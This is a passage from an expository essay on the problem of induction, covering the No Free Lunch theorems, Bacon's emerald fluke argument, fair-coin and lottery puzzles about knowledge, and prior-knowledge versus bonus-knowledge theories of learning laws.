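| NNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other set of predictions would also average 1.5 correct. Each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight cases and nasty in the other four, so any prediction about it is right in four cases. For the three untried kinds, that makes 12 correct predictions over eight cases. The average doesn't depend on how the first five bowls tasted or what the person concluded from them.

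Wolpert inferred that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a standard practice, researchers set aside some of the data, test several methods on it and use the one that does best. On Wolpert's view, this has no more formal justification than using the one that does worst.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that looking at which methods have worked in the past does not help, because we can treat each past problem as an input and its whole solution as the label, and then repeat the counting. They also describe a toy version of evolution in which each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers. Every day the creatures face one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After they face 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that are right about those three. But if every possible rule was equally common at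 the start, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will live through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. So if natural selection explains the harmony that Hume noticed between our habits and the world, some rules must already have been more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues think they were, because molecules can compute simple functions more easily than complicated ones.

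### What follows from the theorem

The calculation is beyond dispute, but its use of equal weights can be questioned. In 1995 Rao and colleagues pointed out that a world where every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely is a random one "in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all methods do equally well there. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. He also argued that equal weights are typical, because as many ways of weighting the labellings favour one algorithm as favour its rival.

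Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this merely assumes equal weights again, this time for the weightings. They also ask what these weights represent. If they are somebody's credences, that person needs a reason to hold them. If they are objective chances, as Wolpert seems to suggest, we would need some reason to think that a chance process produces learning problems and produces them all equally often. They think Wolpert has given neither.

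A weaker conclusion holds without any weights, namely that for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the oatmeal example, if the remaining kinds are all nasty, TTT fails completely and NNN would have been perfect. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert's later account, describes an algorithm's performance as depending on how well it matches the probabilities of the different labellings. Someone who says that one method is better than another is therefore assuming something about the world, though it doesn't follow that all such assumptions are equally good.

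*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports a different objection, that a well-known textbook version of the theorem has little bearing on practice because its worst case makes all inputs equally common, unlike real data. This does matter in practice, since a person who has tried the two kinds of oatmeal that make up most breakfasts will rarely have to guess. But they would still have to guess about a kind they had never tried, and laws are meant to apply to those too.

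Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that the theorems assume a world without structure, and that a general learner needs to assume only that some structure exists. They favour Solomonoff induction, which gives more prior weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. But which programs are short depends on the programming language, just as whether "green" has a simple definition depends on the vocabulary. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this point about neural networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A preference for simple models may explain their success, but it is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and the choice of language is part of that assumption.

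Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language. They suggest favouring hypotheses that are easy to specify using the information one already has. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data. This result limits how much worse the method can do than another predictor, but it does not show that either will predict well.

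Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a more modest position, which seems to be the best supported. Many standard algorithms need both data and a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. Given a model, we can prove that some ways of using the data are better than others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that methods that spread weights over many models do not work from data alone either, since the choice of weights is still restrictive.

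Suppose the oatmeal eater assumes that only temperature affects taste. Four of the eight kinds are hot and four are cold, so any five kinds include at least one of each, and the five tastings are enough to predict the other three. If the assumption is true, all three predictions will be right. Someone who instead assumes that the untried kinds will taste the opposite of what their temperature suggests will then get all three wrong, even though this assumption fits the five tastings equally well.

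## The possibility of a fluke as a bar to knowledge

With suitable assumptions, a sample can make a general claim almost certain, as 100 heads do for the person with the bag of coins. A sceptic can accept this, and accept that the person is right to be so confident, but still argue that they do not know the claim is true, because a fair coin could have landed the same way. This argument depends only on that possibility, and not on the uniformity principle or any demand to justify induction.

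### Three claims about the emeralds

Bacon sets out the argument for the 1,000 emeralds. There is in fact a law that all emeralds are green. A person who does not know this looks at 100 of them. Three claims about this person are all attractive:

1. Before the person looks, it is an open possibility that every emerald is green by fluke.
2. If that possibility is open beforehand, it remains open once the person has seen 100 green emeralds.
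3. Having seen 100 green emeralds, the person is in a position to know that a law makes them all green.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the fluke is still an open possibility after the person has looked. But emeralds that are green by law are not green by fluke. Anyone who knew the law could rule out the fluke, so claim 3 must be false. The argument works just as well for 999 emeralds as for 100.

Claim 2 rests on a simple picture of observation that Bacon calls "What You See is What You Know". On this picture, looking at an emerald adds only its colour to what one knows. If there were only three emeralds, there would be ten possible situations: a law that all are green, a law that all are blue, and eight lawless patterns of colour. Seeing one green emerald eliminates the blue law and four of the lawless patterns. Seeing a second eliminates two more, which leaves the green law and two lawless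 patterns, one in which the third emerald is green and one in which it is blue. If the third emerald is also green, both the green law and the lawless all-green pattern remain.

The argument uses closure twice, first in the proof of claim 2. If the fluke is open beforehand, then by closure nothing the person knows entails that if these 100 emeralds are green, it is a law that all are. Looking adds only the information that the 100 are green. If the law followed from the old knowledge together with this information, this conditional would have followed from the old knowledge alone, and it did not. The argument also uses closure to get from knowing the law to being able to rule out the fluke. This second use is very modest, because without it a person could know that emeralds are green by law and yet be unable to tell whether they are green by fluke.

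A sceptic gives up claim 3. Anyone who accepts closure and thinks that scientists know laws must accept either that people can know before looking that there is no fluke, or that they can learn more from a green emerald than its colour. Bacon takes both options seriously and finds further puzzles for each.

Philosophers had already worried about whether we can know the outcomes of chance processes. Bacon's puzzle is worse because there is a law. The person fails to know it only because, for all they knew at the start, there might not have been one.

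### The comparison with lotteries

Claim 1 is appealing because of a comparison with lotteries. Many people think that nobody can know before the draw that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. If emeralds get their colours at random, the all-green pattern is one of 2<sup>1000</sup> possible patterns, like one ticket in a lottery. Someone unsure whether the colours are random seems no better placed to rule that pattern out.

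Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, imagines a lottery that makes the comparison almost exact. The organisers flip 100 fair coins and assign each possible sequence of heads and tails to one ticket. If we could know that the coins won't all land heads, we could know that the all-heads ticket will lose. But Smith thinks its holder would have no reason to complain to the organisers or try to swap it.

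Our judgements are less consistent than this suggests. If someone is about to flip a coin 1,000 times, it is natural to say we know that it won't land heads every time. Bacon, in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, describes a bank customer with a ten-digit password who learns that a hacker has made a single guess at it. The customer seems to know that the guess failed, though its chance of succeeding was 1 in 10 billion, which is higher than the chance of 100 heads in a row.

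Closure also implies that if we can't know a lottery ticket will lose, we lack some ordinary knowledge that we seem to have. Most people with a lottery ticket would say they know that they won't be living in a mansion next year. If they would buy a mansion after winning, then by closure they are in a position to know that they won't win. So if they can't know that the ticket will lose, they don't know that they won't be living in a mansion either. There are therefore strong intuitions both for and against Claim 1.

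We would like to keep two common opinions, that we don't know our lottery ticket will lose and that we do know some laws. One popular theory says that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. This explains why a person who has seen 100 emeralds that are green by fluke doesn't know the colour of the next. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that current safety theories would need substantial reconstruction to account for both opinions.

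### A thousand fair coins

Dorr and colleagues begin with a principle they call Fair Coins. If you know that a coin is fair and cannot rule out that someone will flip it, then you cannot rule out that it will land tails. They set aside clairvoyance and tricks of naming, such as using "Headsy" to name the first fair coin that someone will flip but that will never land tails.

Now a woman lays out 1,000 fair coins in a row. She will flip them in order until one lands heads or she runs out. An onlooker knows all this. In fact coin 2 will land heads, so she will stop there. Consider four claims about the onlooker before she starts:

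1. He knows that she will not flip coin 1,000.
2. For each coin after the first, if he knows that she will not flip it, he knows that the coin before it will not land tails.
3. For each coin, if he knows that it will not land tails, he knows that she will not flip it.
4. He does not know that she will not flip coin 1.

These claims cannot all be true. If he knows that she won't flip coin 1,000, then by claim 2 he knows that coin 999 won't land tails, and by claim 3 he knows that she won't flip coin 999. Repeating these two steps leads to the conclusion that he knows she won't flip coin 1, which contradicts claim 4.

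Claim 4 is certainly true, because she is about to flip coin 1. Claim 2 is hard to deny, because he knows that if a coin lands tails she will flip the next one. Claim 1 seems true, since she will flip coin 1,000 only if the first 999 all land tails, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>300</sup>. That leaves claim 3, which is Fair Coins applied to this row.

We can see where Fair Coins fails by asking for the smallest number such that he knows she won't flip the coin with that number. If he knows this about coin 1,000 and not about coin 1, there must be one. Say it is 31. He then knows that coin 30 will not land tails, since she would go on to flip coin 31. But for all he knows, she will flip coin 30, because 31 is the *smallest* such number. So he knows that a certain fair coin won't land tails without knowing that she won't flip it. (The word "know" is vague, so there may be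 no coin at which his knowledge definitely begins. Dorr and colleagues think that this still leaves good reason to reject Fair Coins.)

The onlooker knows only that the first 30 coins won't all land tails, so this isn't clairvoyance about coin 30, though it sounds like it. As Rothschild and Spectre explain in *At the threshold of knowledge*, if we know that someone will flip a coin, saying that it won't land tails amounts to saying that it will land heads, and the onlooker doesn't know that about coin 30.

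They also have a reason to reject Fair Coins that does not depend on wanting to avoid scepticism. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires a probability above some threshold. The probability that she flips coin 30 is 1 in 2<sup>29</sup>, and the probability that it lands tails is half that. Depending on the threshold, the claim that the coin won't land tails could be probable enough to know while the claim that she won't flip it is not.

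But this solution is hard to reconcile with closure. It is exactly as improbable that she flips coin 30 and it lands heads. If probability were all that mattered, he could know that this won't happen either, and by closure he would know that she won't flip coin 30. Rothschild and Spectre accept that a theory of this kind may have to give up multi-premise closure. They don't find this surprising, since such a theory already had the same problem with lotteries.

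### Falling leaves

One could keep Fair Coins by denying that the onlooker knows she won't flip coin 1,000, but Dorr and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to most of what we think we know about the future.

Their argument first replaces the fair coins with coins heavily biased towards tails. It seems even more obvious that we cannot know such a coin won't land tails if someone may flip it. But a long enough row leads to the same contradiction. If there are 10,000 coins, each with a 99 per cent chance of landing tails, the flipper's chance of reaching the last is about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>43</sup>.

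The maple leaf example works in the same way. Suppose that if the leaf is on the tree at the start of any hour, it has a 99 per cent chance of still being there at the end. Its chance of lasting 90 days is then about 1 in 2.7 billion, and we would ordinarily say we know that it will be gone by February. If we do know this, there must be a first hour by the end of which we know the leaf will have fallen. For all we know, it will still be there when that hour begins, and if it is, it will probably last the hour. Yet we know that it will be gone by the end of the hour.

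Someone who insists on Fair Coins will presumably object to this too, and will have to deny that we know the leaf will fall. That denial also limits what we can know about the present and the past. If we can't know in November that the leaf will be gone by February, we can't know in February that it has gone, unless we have seen the tree or heard about it.

Rothschild and Spectre doubt that much of our knowledge of the future depends on processes like this. They call the leaf example "highly unrealistic" and think radioactive decay is a better physical parallel. Someone who accepts Fair Coins might then have to deny only that we can know that a set of unstable particles will decay within any finite time.

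This would limit the damage if few ordinary processes were made up of many small chances. Timothy Williamson, in *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, notes that according to quantum mechanics many of our everyday beliefs about the future have a small chance of being false. For example, when someone pours milk into tea, there is some chance that the molecules will collide in such a way that the milk stays in a lump. But the argument requires something close to a row of independent coin flips, and it is less clear that these collisions resemble one.

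### Learning that a coin is not fair

Dorr and colleagues argue that the principle that best explains the appeal of Fair Coins may make it impossible to know even that the leaf's *chance* of falling is very high. The principle, which they call Possible Future Unlikelihood, is that if, for all you know, a claim has or will have a substantial chance of being true, then, for all you know, it is true. A substantial chance can be well below one half.

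If someone might flip a fair coin, then for all we know there will be a moment when it has an even chance of landing tails. The principle then implies that, for all we know, it will land tails, as Fair Coins requires. But the principle also covers coins that are only possibly fair.

Now consider a woman who flips a double-headed coin without knowing what kind of coin it is. The argument goes as follows:

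1. If anyone can learn anything substantial about chances, she can learn that this coin is not fair by flipping it many times and seeing only heads.
2. There is then a first flip after which she is in a position to know that it is not fair. Say it is the twentieth.
3. Just before the twentieth flip, the coin is fair for all she knows.
4. So, for all she knows, there is a 50 per cent chance that the coin is fair and will land heads on this flip.
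5. By Possible Future Unlikelihood, it is true for all she knows that the coin is fair and will land heads.
6. She sees it land heads and infers that it is not fair.

The last step conflicts with a principle they call Inferential Anti-Dogmatism, on which, if for all you know *P* is true and *Q* is false, you cannot come to know *Q* just by learning *P* and inferring *Q* from it and what you already knew. Here *P* is that the coin lands heads, and *Q* is that it is not fair. The same reasoning applies whichever flip we choose, so she can never learn that the coin is not fair.

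Bacon's first claim concerned a whole pattern of colours that was extremely improbable from the start. In this argument, each use of the principle concerns a single flip with an even chance, so no such claim about a long run is needed. This makes the argument harder to resist, but it also shows what is odd about the principle. If the coin came from the bag, the odds against its being fair are already more than 500,000 to 1 after 19 heads. Under the principle, "fair and about to land heads" is still an open possibility as long as the coin might be fair, whatever the odds.

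Dorr and colleagues do not want to "overstate the significance" of the argument, since many people who doubt that we know much about the future already have to reject Inferential Anti-Dogmatism. These people think that we can know nothing about the future that has any chance of being false, but that we can learn about the present by ordinary inference. When a digital thermometer reads 45 degrees, for example, we can infer that the temperature is between 40 and 50. Before we looked, there was a tiny chance that the temperature would jump to 55 and that an equally improbable fault would make the thermometer read 45 anyway. On this view, we could not rule this out beforehand, but we know from the reading that it did not happen. People who accept this about thermometers can say the same about the twentieth flip.

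They can still find Possible Future Unlikelihood awkward. It rules out knowing that a row of fair coins will not all land tails if someone flips them one after another, because every coin but the last might land tails, leaving an even chance that they all do. It doesn't rule out knowing this if someone flips them all at once, because the chance of all tails is then never more than tiny. It would be bizarre if our knowledge depended on whether someone flips the coins in turn or together.

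Other principles that might support Fair Coins do worse. One is that if a claim has a substantial chance *given* something that is true for all you know, then the claim is true for all you know. Suppose Jack has tens of thousands of acquaintances, and lightning will strike one of them, Jill, this week. Then it is true, and so true for all Jack knows, that lightning will strike Jack or Jill. Given that it strikes one of them, there is a substantial chance that it strikes Jack. The principle therefore implies that Jack does not know he is safe from lightning this week, merely because it will strike one of his acquaintances.

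Dorr and colleagues propose keeping only a weaker principle: if a coin *is* fair and someone *will* flip it, then for all you know it will land tails. An actual chance of tails then prevents you from knowing that the coin won't land tails, but the mere possibility of such a chance does not. They compare this to seeing a barn. Perhaps you can't know that it is a barn if the area is full of convincing fakes, but it does not follow that you must first know that there are no fakes.

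The woman's double-headed coin never had any chance of landing tails, so the weaker principle does not prevent her from learning that it isn't fair. She has to be right about the coin, but she does not have to rule out beforehand that it is fair and will keep landing heads.

The proposal has a drawback, which Goodman and Salow (2017) examine in *Taking a chance on KK*. If anyone who knows something is also in a position to know that they know it, then the onlooker, who knows that coin 30 won't land tails, could know that he knows this. The weaker principle implies that he could not know that the coin won't land tails if the woman were going to flip it. So if he also knows the weaker principle, he can deduce that she won't flip the coin, which makes Fair Coins true again. Dorr and colleagues avoid this by denying that people who know something can always know that they know it. Goodman and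 Salow explore ways to keep that idea instead, using an account of which outcomes are more normal than others.

### Smith's defence of the coin principle

A philosopher could deny that we have knowledge in any of these cases and say that we have justified beliefs instead. Dorr and colleagues reply that the puzzle also arises for justification. It is just as plausible that we can be justified in believing that a fair coin won't land tails only if we are justified in believing that nobody will flip it. The same argument then shows that the onlooker isn't justified in believing that the woman won't flip coin 1,000.

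Smith (2017), in *Coin trials*, accepts this conclusion and denies that general scepticism follows. On what Smith calls the risk minimisation theory, a belief is justified if it is sufficiently unlikely to be false, given the evidence. This theory conflicts with the coin principle, as the probabilities for the first few coins show:

| Coin | Probability that she flips it | Probability that it lands tails |
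|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 |

If we tolerate a risk of error below 0.1, we may believe that coin 4 won't land tails but not that it won't be flipped. Smith thinks this counts against the theory, partly because it makes the coin principle's appeal hard to explain. Rothschild and Spectre's explanation of that appeal weakens this complaint.

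Smith prefers the *normic* theory, on which a belief is justified if its being false would be abnormal, given the evidence. A situation is abnormal in this sense if it would need some special explanation, not merely if it is rare. If milk smells fresh and is within its date but has gone off, there must be some explanation, such as a wrong date on the carton. But a fair coin's landing tails needs no more explanation than its landing heads. So if it would be normal for the woman to flip a coin, it would be normal for it to land tails, and the coin principle holds. It would also be normal for the coin to land tails 999 times in a row, since that needs no more explanation than any other sequence. The onlooker is justified in believing that this is extremely unlikely, but not that it won't happen.

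Other beliefs about the future can still be justified. Suppose someone sets a computer to sound an alarm at a random moment in the next two hours. For most of that time, if the alarm has not yet sounded, it will probably stay silent for another minute. But if it is still silent after two hours, the computer has malfunctioned. We are therefore justified in believing that the alarm will sound within the two hours.

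A flatmate who has promised to be home within two hours is a more typical case. The flatmate's absence doesn't start to need explaining at any particular minute, but after 24 hours it clearly does. The argument that one more minute can never make the difference has the same flaw as the argument that removing one grain can never stop a heap of sand from being a heap.

Smith is less definite about the leaf. If a leaf still on the tree at the end of winter would mean something was wrong with the tree or the season, we are justified in believing that the leaf will fall. If shedding leaves is like flipping coins, we may believe only that it is very likely to fall. Smith argues that either way, the answer depends on whether the leaf's staying on the tree would need explaining, and that the argument about successive hours adds nothing.

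If knowledge requires justified belief, this theory also preserves the original Fair Coins principle, and the onlooker does not know that she won't flip coin 1,000. That seems tolerable for a strange game, but it is much less tolerable for the bag of coins. A fair coin that lands heads 100 times needs no special explanation either, so on Smith's theory the person is not even justified in believing that the coin is double-headed. Smith acknowledges this in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* and reports the objection that we come to believe in laws in much the same way, from long runs of uniform cases. Smith disagrees that the coin is a good model for laws, but leaves the reasons for another occasion.

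## Ruling out the fluke before looking or only afterwards

Bacon considers two ways for someone who accepts closure to explain how a person could learn a law from observing 100 green emeralds. On the *prior-knowledge theory*, the person could rule out the fluke before looking. On the *bonus-knowledge theory*, they could not, but they learn more from looking than the emeralds' colours.

### Knowing beforehand

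Suppose a law makes all 1,000 emeralds green, and a person is about to look at 100 of them. On the prior-knowledge theory, the person is already in a position to know that those 100 will all be green only if a law makes them so. They do not know whether there is a law or what colours they will see. But if all 100 turn out green, they can deduce that there is a law.

The main argument for the theory is that people seem to have this sort of knowledge, since most of us would say we know that a fair coin won't land heads 1,000 times in a row, although Smith would disagree. In *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, Bacon also argues from the fact that people learn by induction. Bacon thinks that someone who sees 1,000 coins all land heads can learn that the coins are double-headed only if they already knew that the coins would not all land heads if they were fair. That step assumes that the person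 learns nothing from the flips except how the coins landed, so a defender of bonus knowledge will reject it.

This knowledge comes before the observations, but it still depends on what the world is like. If all 100 emeralds are green by fluke, the belief that this won't happen is false. If only 99 of them are green by fluke, the belief is true but could easily have been false.

### Alice and the next emerald

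Suppose Alice needs to see 100 green emeralds to learn the law and has seen 99. On this theory, she already knew that without a law, the 100 would not all be green. She is therefore in a position to know that if no law makes emeralds green, the next one will be blue. (This "if" claim means only that either there is a law or the next emerald is blue.) The consequence is baffling, because if the colours are random, she should have no idea what colour the next one will be.

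Bacon formulates a principle, *epistemic independence*, that would prevent her from knowing it. If, before anyone looks, it is an open possibility that all the emeralds in some group are green by fluke, then it is also an open possibility that they and any one further emerald are all green by fluke. But this principle is incompatible with the prior-knowledge theory:

1. Before anyone looks, it is an open possibility that emerald 1 is green although there is no law.
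2. By epistemic independence, it is an open possibility that emeralds 1 and 2 are both green by fluke.
3. By epistemic independence again, it is an open possibility that emeralds 1, 2 and 3 are all green by fluke.
4. After 99 applications of the principle, it is an open possibility that all 100 are green by fluke.

Defenders of prior knowledge must therefore say that adding a single emerald can turn an open possibility into one that the person can rule out. The row of fair coins that Dorr and colleagues describe gives independent reason to accept this. The onlooker cannot rule out 29 tails but can rule out 30, and this similar boundary involves no theory of induction.

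### Why some emeralds must teach more than others

A harder problem comes from the idea that it doesn't matter which emeralds a person looks at. Imagine that 100 emeralds are lying on a table and that seeing them would teach someone the law. If another person had secretly swapped them for 100 other green emeralds, it seems that seeing those would have taught the law just as well. Bacon calls this *emerald anonymity*. Together with closure and the simple picture of observation, it leads to an absurd result:

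1. Seeing these 100 green emeralds would put the person in a position to know that there is a law. Since looking adds only the colours, the person must already know that if these 100 are green, there is a law.
2. By emerald anonymity, the person knows the same about every other group of 100.
3. By closure, the person can put all this together, and so knows that if any 100 emeralds are green, there is a law.
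4. The person therefore knows that if there is no law, fewer than 100 of the 1,000 emeralds are green, and more than 90 per cent are blue.

Nobody can know this before looking at any emeralds. The problem is worse if the person can also rule out beforehand that any 100 emeralds are *blue* by fluke. Out of 1,000 emeralds, at least 500 must share a colour, so the person would know before looking that there is a law.

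One could reply that the number of emeralds a person needs to see grows with the total, so that they must always see, say, 60 per cent. Then they would know beforehand only that more than 40 per cent would be blue if there were no law, which is much more believable. But physicists have observed only a tiny fraction of all electrons, so on this proposal they could not know any law about electrons by induction.

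Bacon concludes that defenders of prior knowledge should reject emerald anonymity. They then have to explain why a person could learn more from one set of 100 green emeralds than from another.

### Learning more than the colours

Defenders of the bonus-knowledge theory avoid claiming that people know about lawless emeralds in advance, but they have to explain what else a person learns from looking. They could say that the 100th observation teaches the person that the emeralds seen so far are not green by fluke. But the 100th emerald was just the one the person happened to pick up last, and it would be strange if it taught so much more than the 57th.

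They could say instead that each observation teaches a person both that an emerald is green and that they have observed it. Perhaps nobody can know in advance that emeralds 1 to 100 won't all be green by fluke, but a person can know that it would be too great a coincidence if the emeralds they look at, whichever those are, were all green by fluke. Bacon objects that looking at an emerald has no effect on its colour. On this version, someone who has seen 99 green emeralds could say that the next one might be green by chance, but won't be if they look at it. And someone who knew in advance which emeralds they would look at would already know that those won't all be green by fluke, as on the prior-knowledge theory.

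Bacon's final version is more plausible. The person learns only a colour from each observation, but the 100 colours together entitle them to infer that there is a law, even though the colours don't entail it. Whichever emerald came last would have completed the set, so no emerald is special. But the inference violates the principle that Dorr and colleagues call Inferential Anti-Dogmatism, since it was an open possibility beforehand that the 100 emeralds were green by fluke.

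### Ruling out what has become more probable

Bacon strengthens this objection with an argument that Roger White first made about perception. White was arguing against dogmatism, the view that seeming to see your hands can put you in a position to know that you have hands, even if you could not previously rule out being a handless brain in a vat with the same experience. The argument relies on the principle that if you cannot rule something out before getting evidence, and the evidence makes it more probable, you cannot rule it out afterwards.

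Observing a uniform sample makes a fluke more probable. In the bag-of-coins case, the probability that the coin is fair and lands heads 100 times is 1 in 2<sup>101</sup> before the first flip and about 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, twice as high, after 100 heads. Bacon says that the probability of an emerald fluke would rise by orders of magnitude, which is right if a law seemed very improbable at the start. On the bonus-knowledge theory, the person becomes able to rule out the fluke just as it becomes more probable.

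This is less strange than it sounds. The probability of the fluke doubles because the flips have eliminated every other result a fair coin could have produced. Its probability relative to the remaining alternative has not changed. Before the flips, though, 100 heads was one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally probable results for a fair coin, and the person had no reason to dismiss that one in particular. Afterwards, the only alternative to the fluke is about 10<sup>30</sup> times as probable.

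Timothy Williamson holds that everything a person knows is part of their evidence, and this view faces a further difficulty. Evidence has a probability of 1, but after 100 heads the probability that the coin is double-headed is still slightly below 1. Jeffrey Dunn argues that Bayesian reasoning therefore leaves no room for evidence gained by inductive inference. Williamson replies that his account can meet this challenge without being changed.

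### The bet and the tipping point

Bacon also describes a bet in which a bookie sells a $2 ticket that pays a huge sum if the first 100 emeralds are green by fluke. Someone who cannot rule out the fluke beforehand buys it. If any of the 100 is blue, the ticket is worthless and the bookie keeps the $2. If all are green, the buyer now knows that it was no fluke and sells the ticket back for $1. The bookie can know in advance that they will gain either $2 or $1.

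With the bag of coins, $2 is a fair price for the ticket only if it pays 2<sup>102</sup> dollars, or about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. After 100 heads, the ticket's expected value is nearly $4. The bookie can buy it for $1 only from somebody who treats what they know as certain, however much is at stake. So a defender of bonus knowledge who thinks people can know things whose probability is slightly below 1 can advise keeping the ticket.

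Bacon's remaining objection concerns the *tipping point*, the number of green emeralds at which a person first becomes able to know that there is a law. Suppose it is 100, and that a person has learned this by studying how other people come to know such laws. If they also know that they will look at emeralds 1 to 100, they know in advance that if those are all green, they will be in a position to know that there is a law. Since nobody can be in a position to know something false, they can deduce that if emeralds 1 to 100 are all green, there is a law. According to the prior-knowledge theory, this is exactly what they could know. They don't need to know the exact tipping point, since any number they know to be high enough will do.

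A defender of bonus knowledge can reply that the person knows only a weaker claim, that *if there is a law* and the 100 emeralds are green, they will be in a position to know the law. Bacon doubts that a person would need to look at emeralds to know the stronger claim, because they could learn it from the success of past inductive inferences, or perhaps know it innately. But to learn it from past inferences, a person must already have gained knowledge from some of them. Unless the stronger claim is known innately, the first person to learn a law from a sample could not already have known it, so the objection leaves room for bonus knowledge in that case.

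### A margin for error around the actual pattern

A defender of prior knowledge still has to say which patterns a person can rule out in advance. Bacon's 2014 paper answers a simpler version of this question, in which there is no doubt about the chances. Tomorrow somebody will flip 1,000 coins on different planets, and you know that they are all fair. Bacon starts from the claim that you can rule out at least one sequence of heads and tails and adds three assumptions:

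- When you see how a coin landed, you learn that and nothing more, and you lose no knowledge.
- Seeing how one coin landed never enables you to rule out a combination of results for *other* coins that was previously an open possibility.
- The number of sequences that remain open after you see how a coin landed does not depend on which coin it was.

It follows that there is some number *k* such that the open sequences are exactly those that differ from the actual one in at most *k* places. If a sequence is open and you saw the actual results for some of the coins it gets wrong, its results for the other coins would remain open. So the sequence with those mistakes corrected must have been open too. Suppose an open sequence is wrong about exactly five coins. If you saw all the other coins, all 32 combinations for those five would remain open. By the third assumption, the same holds for any other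 five coins, so every sequence with five mistakes is open.

In this model, the person with a ten-digit password, like the owner of the coins, can rule out a particular guess if it is not too close to the truth. If 999 of the 1,000 coins will land heads, their owner cannot rule out that all of them will. This fits the idea that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false.

Suppose *k* is 10 in this model. Nearly all the open sequences then differ from the actual one in about 10 places out of 1,000, so any particular coin lands as it actually will in about 99 per cent of them. If your evidence includes everything you are in a position to know, a fair coin that is about to land heads is 99 per cent likely to do so on your evidence. If *k* is 60, the figure is still 94 per cent. Betting on these probabilities would clearly be irrational, so Bacon concludes that evidence is narrower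 than knowledge, perhaps limited to what people have seen, heard, remembered and so on.

If all 1,000 coins will land heads, the model also implies that you are in a position to know that at least 990 will. Bacon replies that hardly anyone would believe this, so hardly anyone would know it. A person could gain nearly all the available knowledge about individual sequences by believing of each one that it won't occur. Exactly one of those beliefs would be false, and only a tiny proportion would fail to be knowledge. But the person would have to avoid combining them, since together they imply that no sequence will occur.

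Goodman and Salow criticise theories on which people can rule out whatever is not close to the actual situation. If one situation is close to another, the second is also close to the first, but ignorance does not seem to work both ways. Someone whose scale is badly wrong can't rule out that it is accurate, while someone whose scale is accurate can rule out that it is badly wrong. They also mention Bacon's 1,000 heads, since on these theories a person in that very unusual situation could rule out the ordinary one in which about half the coins land heads.

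### The colours emeralds would have had without a law

The 2014 model does not work for emeralds if there may be a law. If all the emeralds are green, the fluke matches their actual colours perfectly, so a margin around the actual pattern would never exclude it. Bacon's later paper instead centres the margin on the pattern the emeralds *would have had* if no law had made them green.

Suppose a man knows that his keys are either in the house or in the car, and they are in fact in the car. If they had been in the house, they would have been on the mantelpiece or the table as usual. Once he has checked those places, he can know that the keys are in the car without searching the rest of the house. But if his daughter likes to throw them behind the sofa, and they would have been there had they been in the house, then checking the mantelpiece and the table is not enough.

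Bacon explains the difference with an inference about what could easily have happened. If one thing could easily have been true, and a second would have been true if the first were, then both could easily have been true. The keys could easily have been in the house, and if they had been, they would have been behind the sofa. So they could easily have been behind the sofa, and the man has not ruled that out.

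The same reasoning applies to samples. Suppose that millions of years ago, aliens vaporised every crystal in New Mexico that was not green. Today Anna looks at 100 emeralds in California and Beth looks at 100 in New Mexico. All of them are green, it is a law that all emeralds are green, and neither woman has heard of the aliens. Anna seems able to learn the law, but Beth does not, because her emeralds would have been green even if there were no such law. This is a counterexample to emerald anonymity. Bacon thinks it also refutes the view that a person knows a law as soon as it is probable enough on their evidence, since Anna's and Beth's evidence supports the law equally well.

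In the resulting model, a person who has not yet looked cannot rule out a law either way, nor any lawless pattern that differs in at most *k* places from the one the emeralds would have had without a law. They can rule out all other lawless patterns. Here is an example with *k* = 1:

| Emerald | Colour it would have had without a law | Colour seen | Differences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | green | 0 |
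| 2 | blue | green | 1 |
| 3 | green | green | 1 |
| 4 | blue | green | 2 |

After the fourth emerald, there are more differences than any open lawless pattern allows, so the person is in a position to know that there is a law. Emeralds 1 and 3 did not contribute to this.

If *k* is 10 and about half the emeralds would have been blue without a law, the person will typically need to see about 22 emeralds, since the eleventh that would have been blue settles the matter. A sample of 100 will fail to settle it only if 10 or fewer would have been blue. If every pattern is equally common, this happens about once in 65 quadrillion cases. Bacon regards someone with such a sample as unlucky in the way a brain in a vat is, and sees no threat to other people's knowledge. The model also avoids the absurd result about blue emeralds. In most cases, the person knows in advance only that roughly half the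 emeralds would be green if there were no law.

### What the model costs

To support the model, Bacon derives it from two principles that resemble the rejected ones. *Symmetry* replaces emerald anonymity. If some way of colouring one group of emeralds would leave a certain number of lawless patterns open, then some way of colouring any other group of the same size would leave the same number open. The colourings may differ, so green need not be equally informative for every emerald. *Counterfactual independence* replaces epistemic independence. If it is open that some emeralds have certain colours by fluke, it is also open both that they do and that a further emerald has the colour it would have had without a law. The derivation runs much as it did for the coins, with the lawless pattern in place of the actual one.

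The drawback appears when we return to someone like Alice. In the example with *k* = 1, the allowance is used up after the second emerald. Such a person is then in a position to know that if there is no law, emerald 3 is green, emerald 4 is blue, and every later emerald has exactly the colour it would have had without a law. They have no way of working out what those colours are. So the model still allows the strange knowledge that made the prior-knowledge theory hard to believe, and it allows a great deal of it just before the tipping point.

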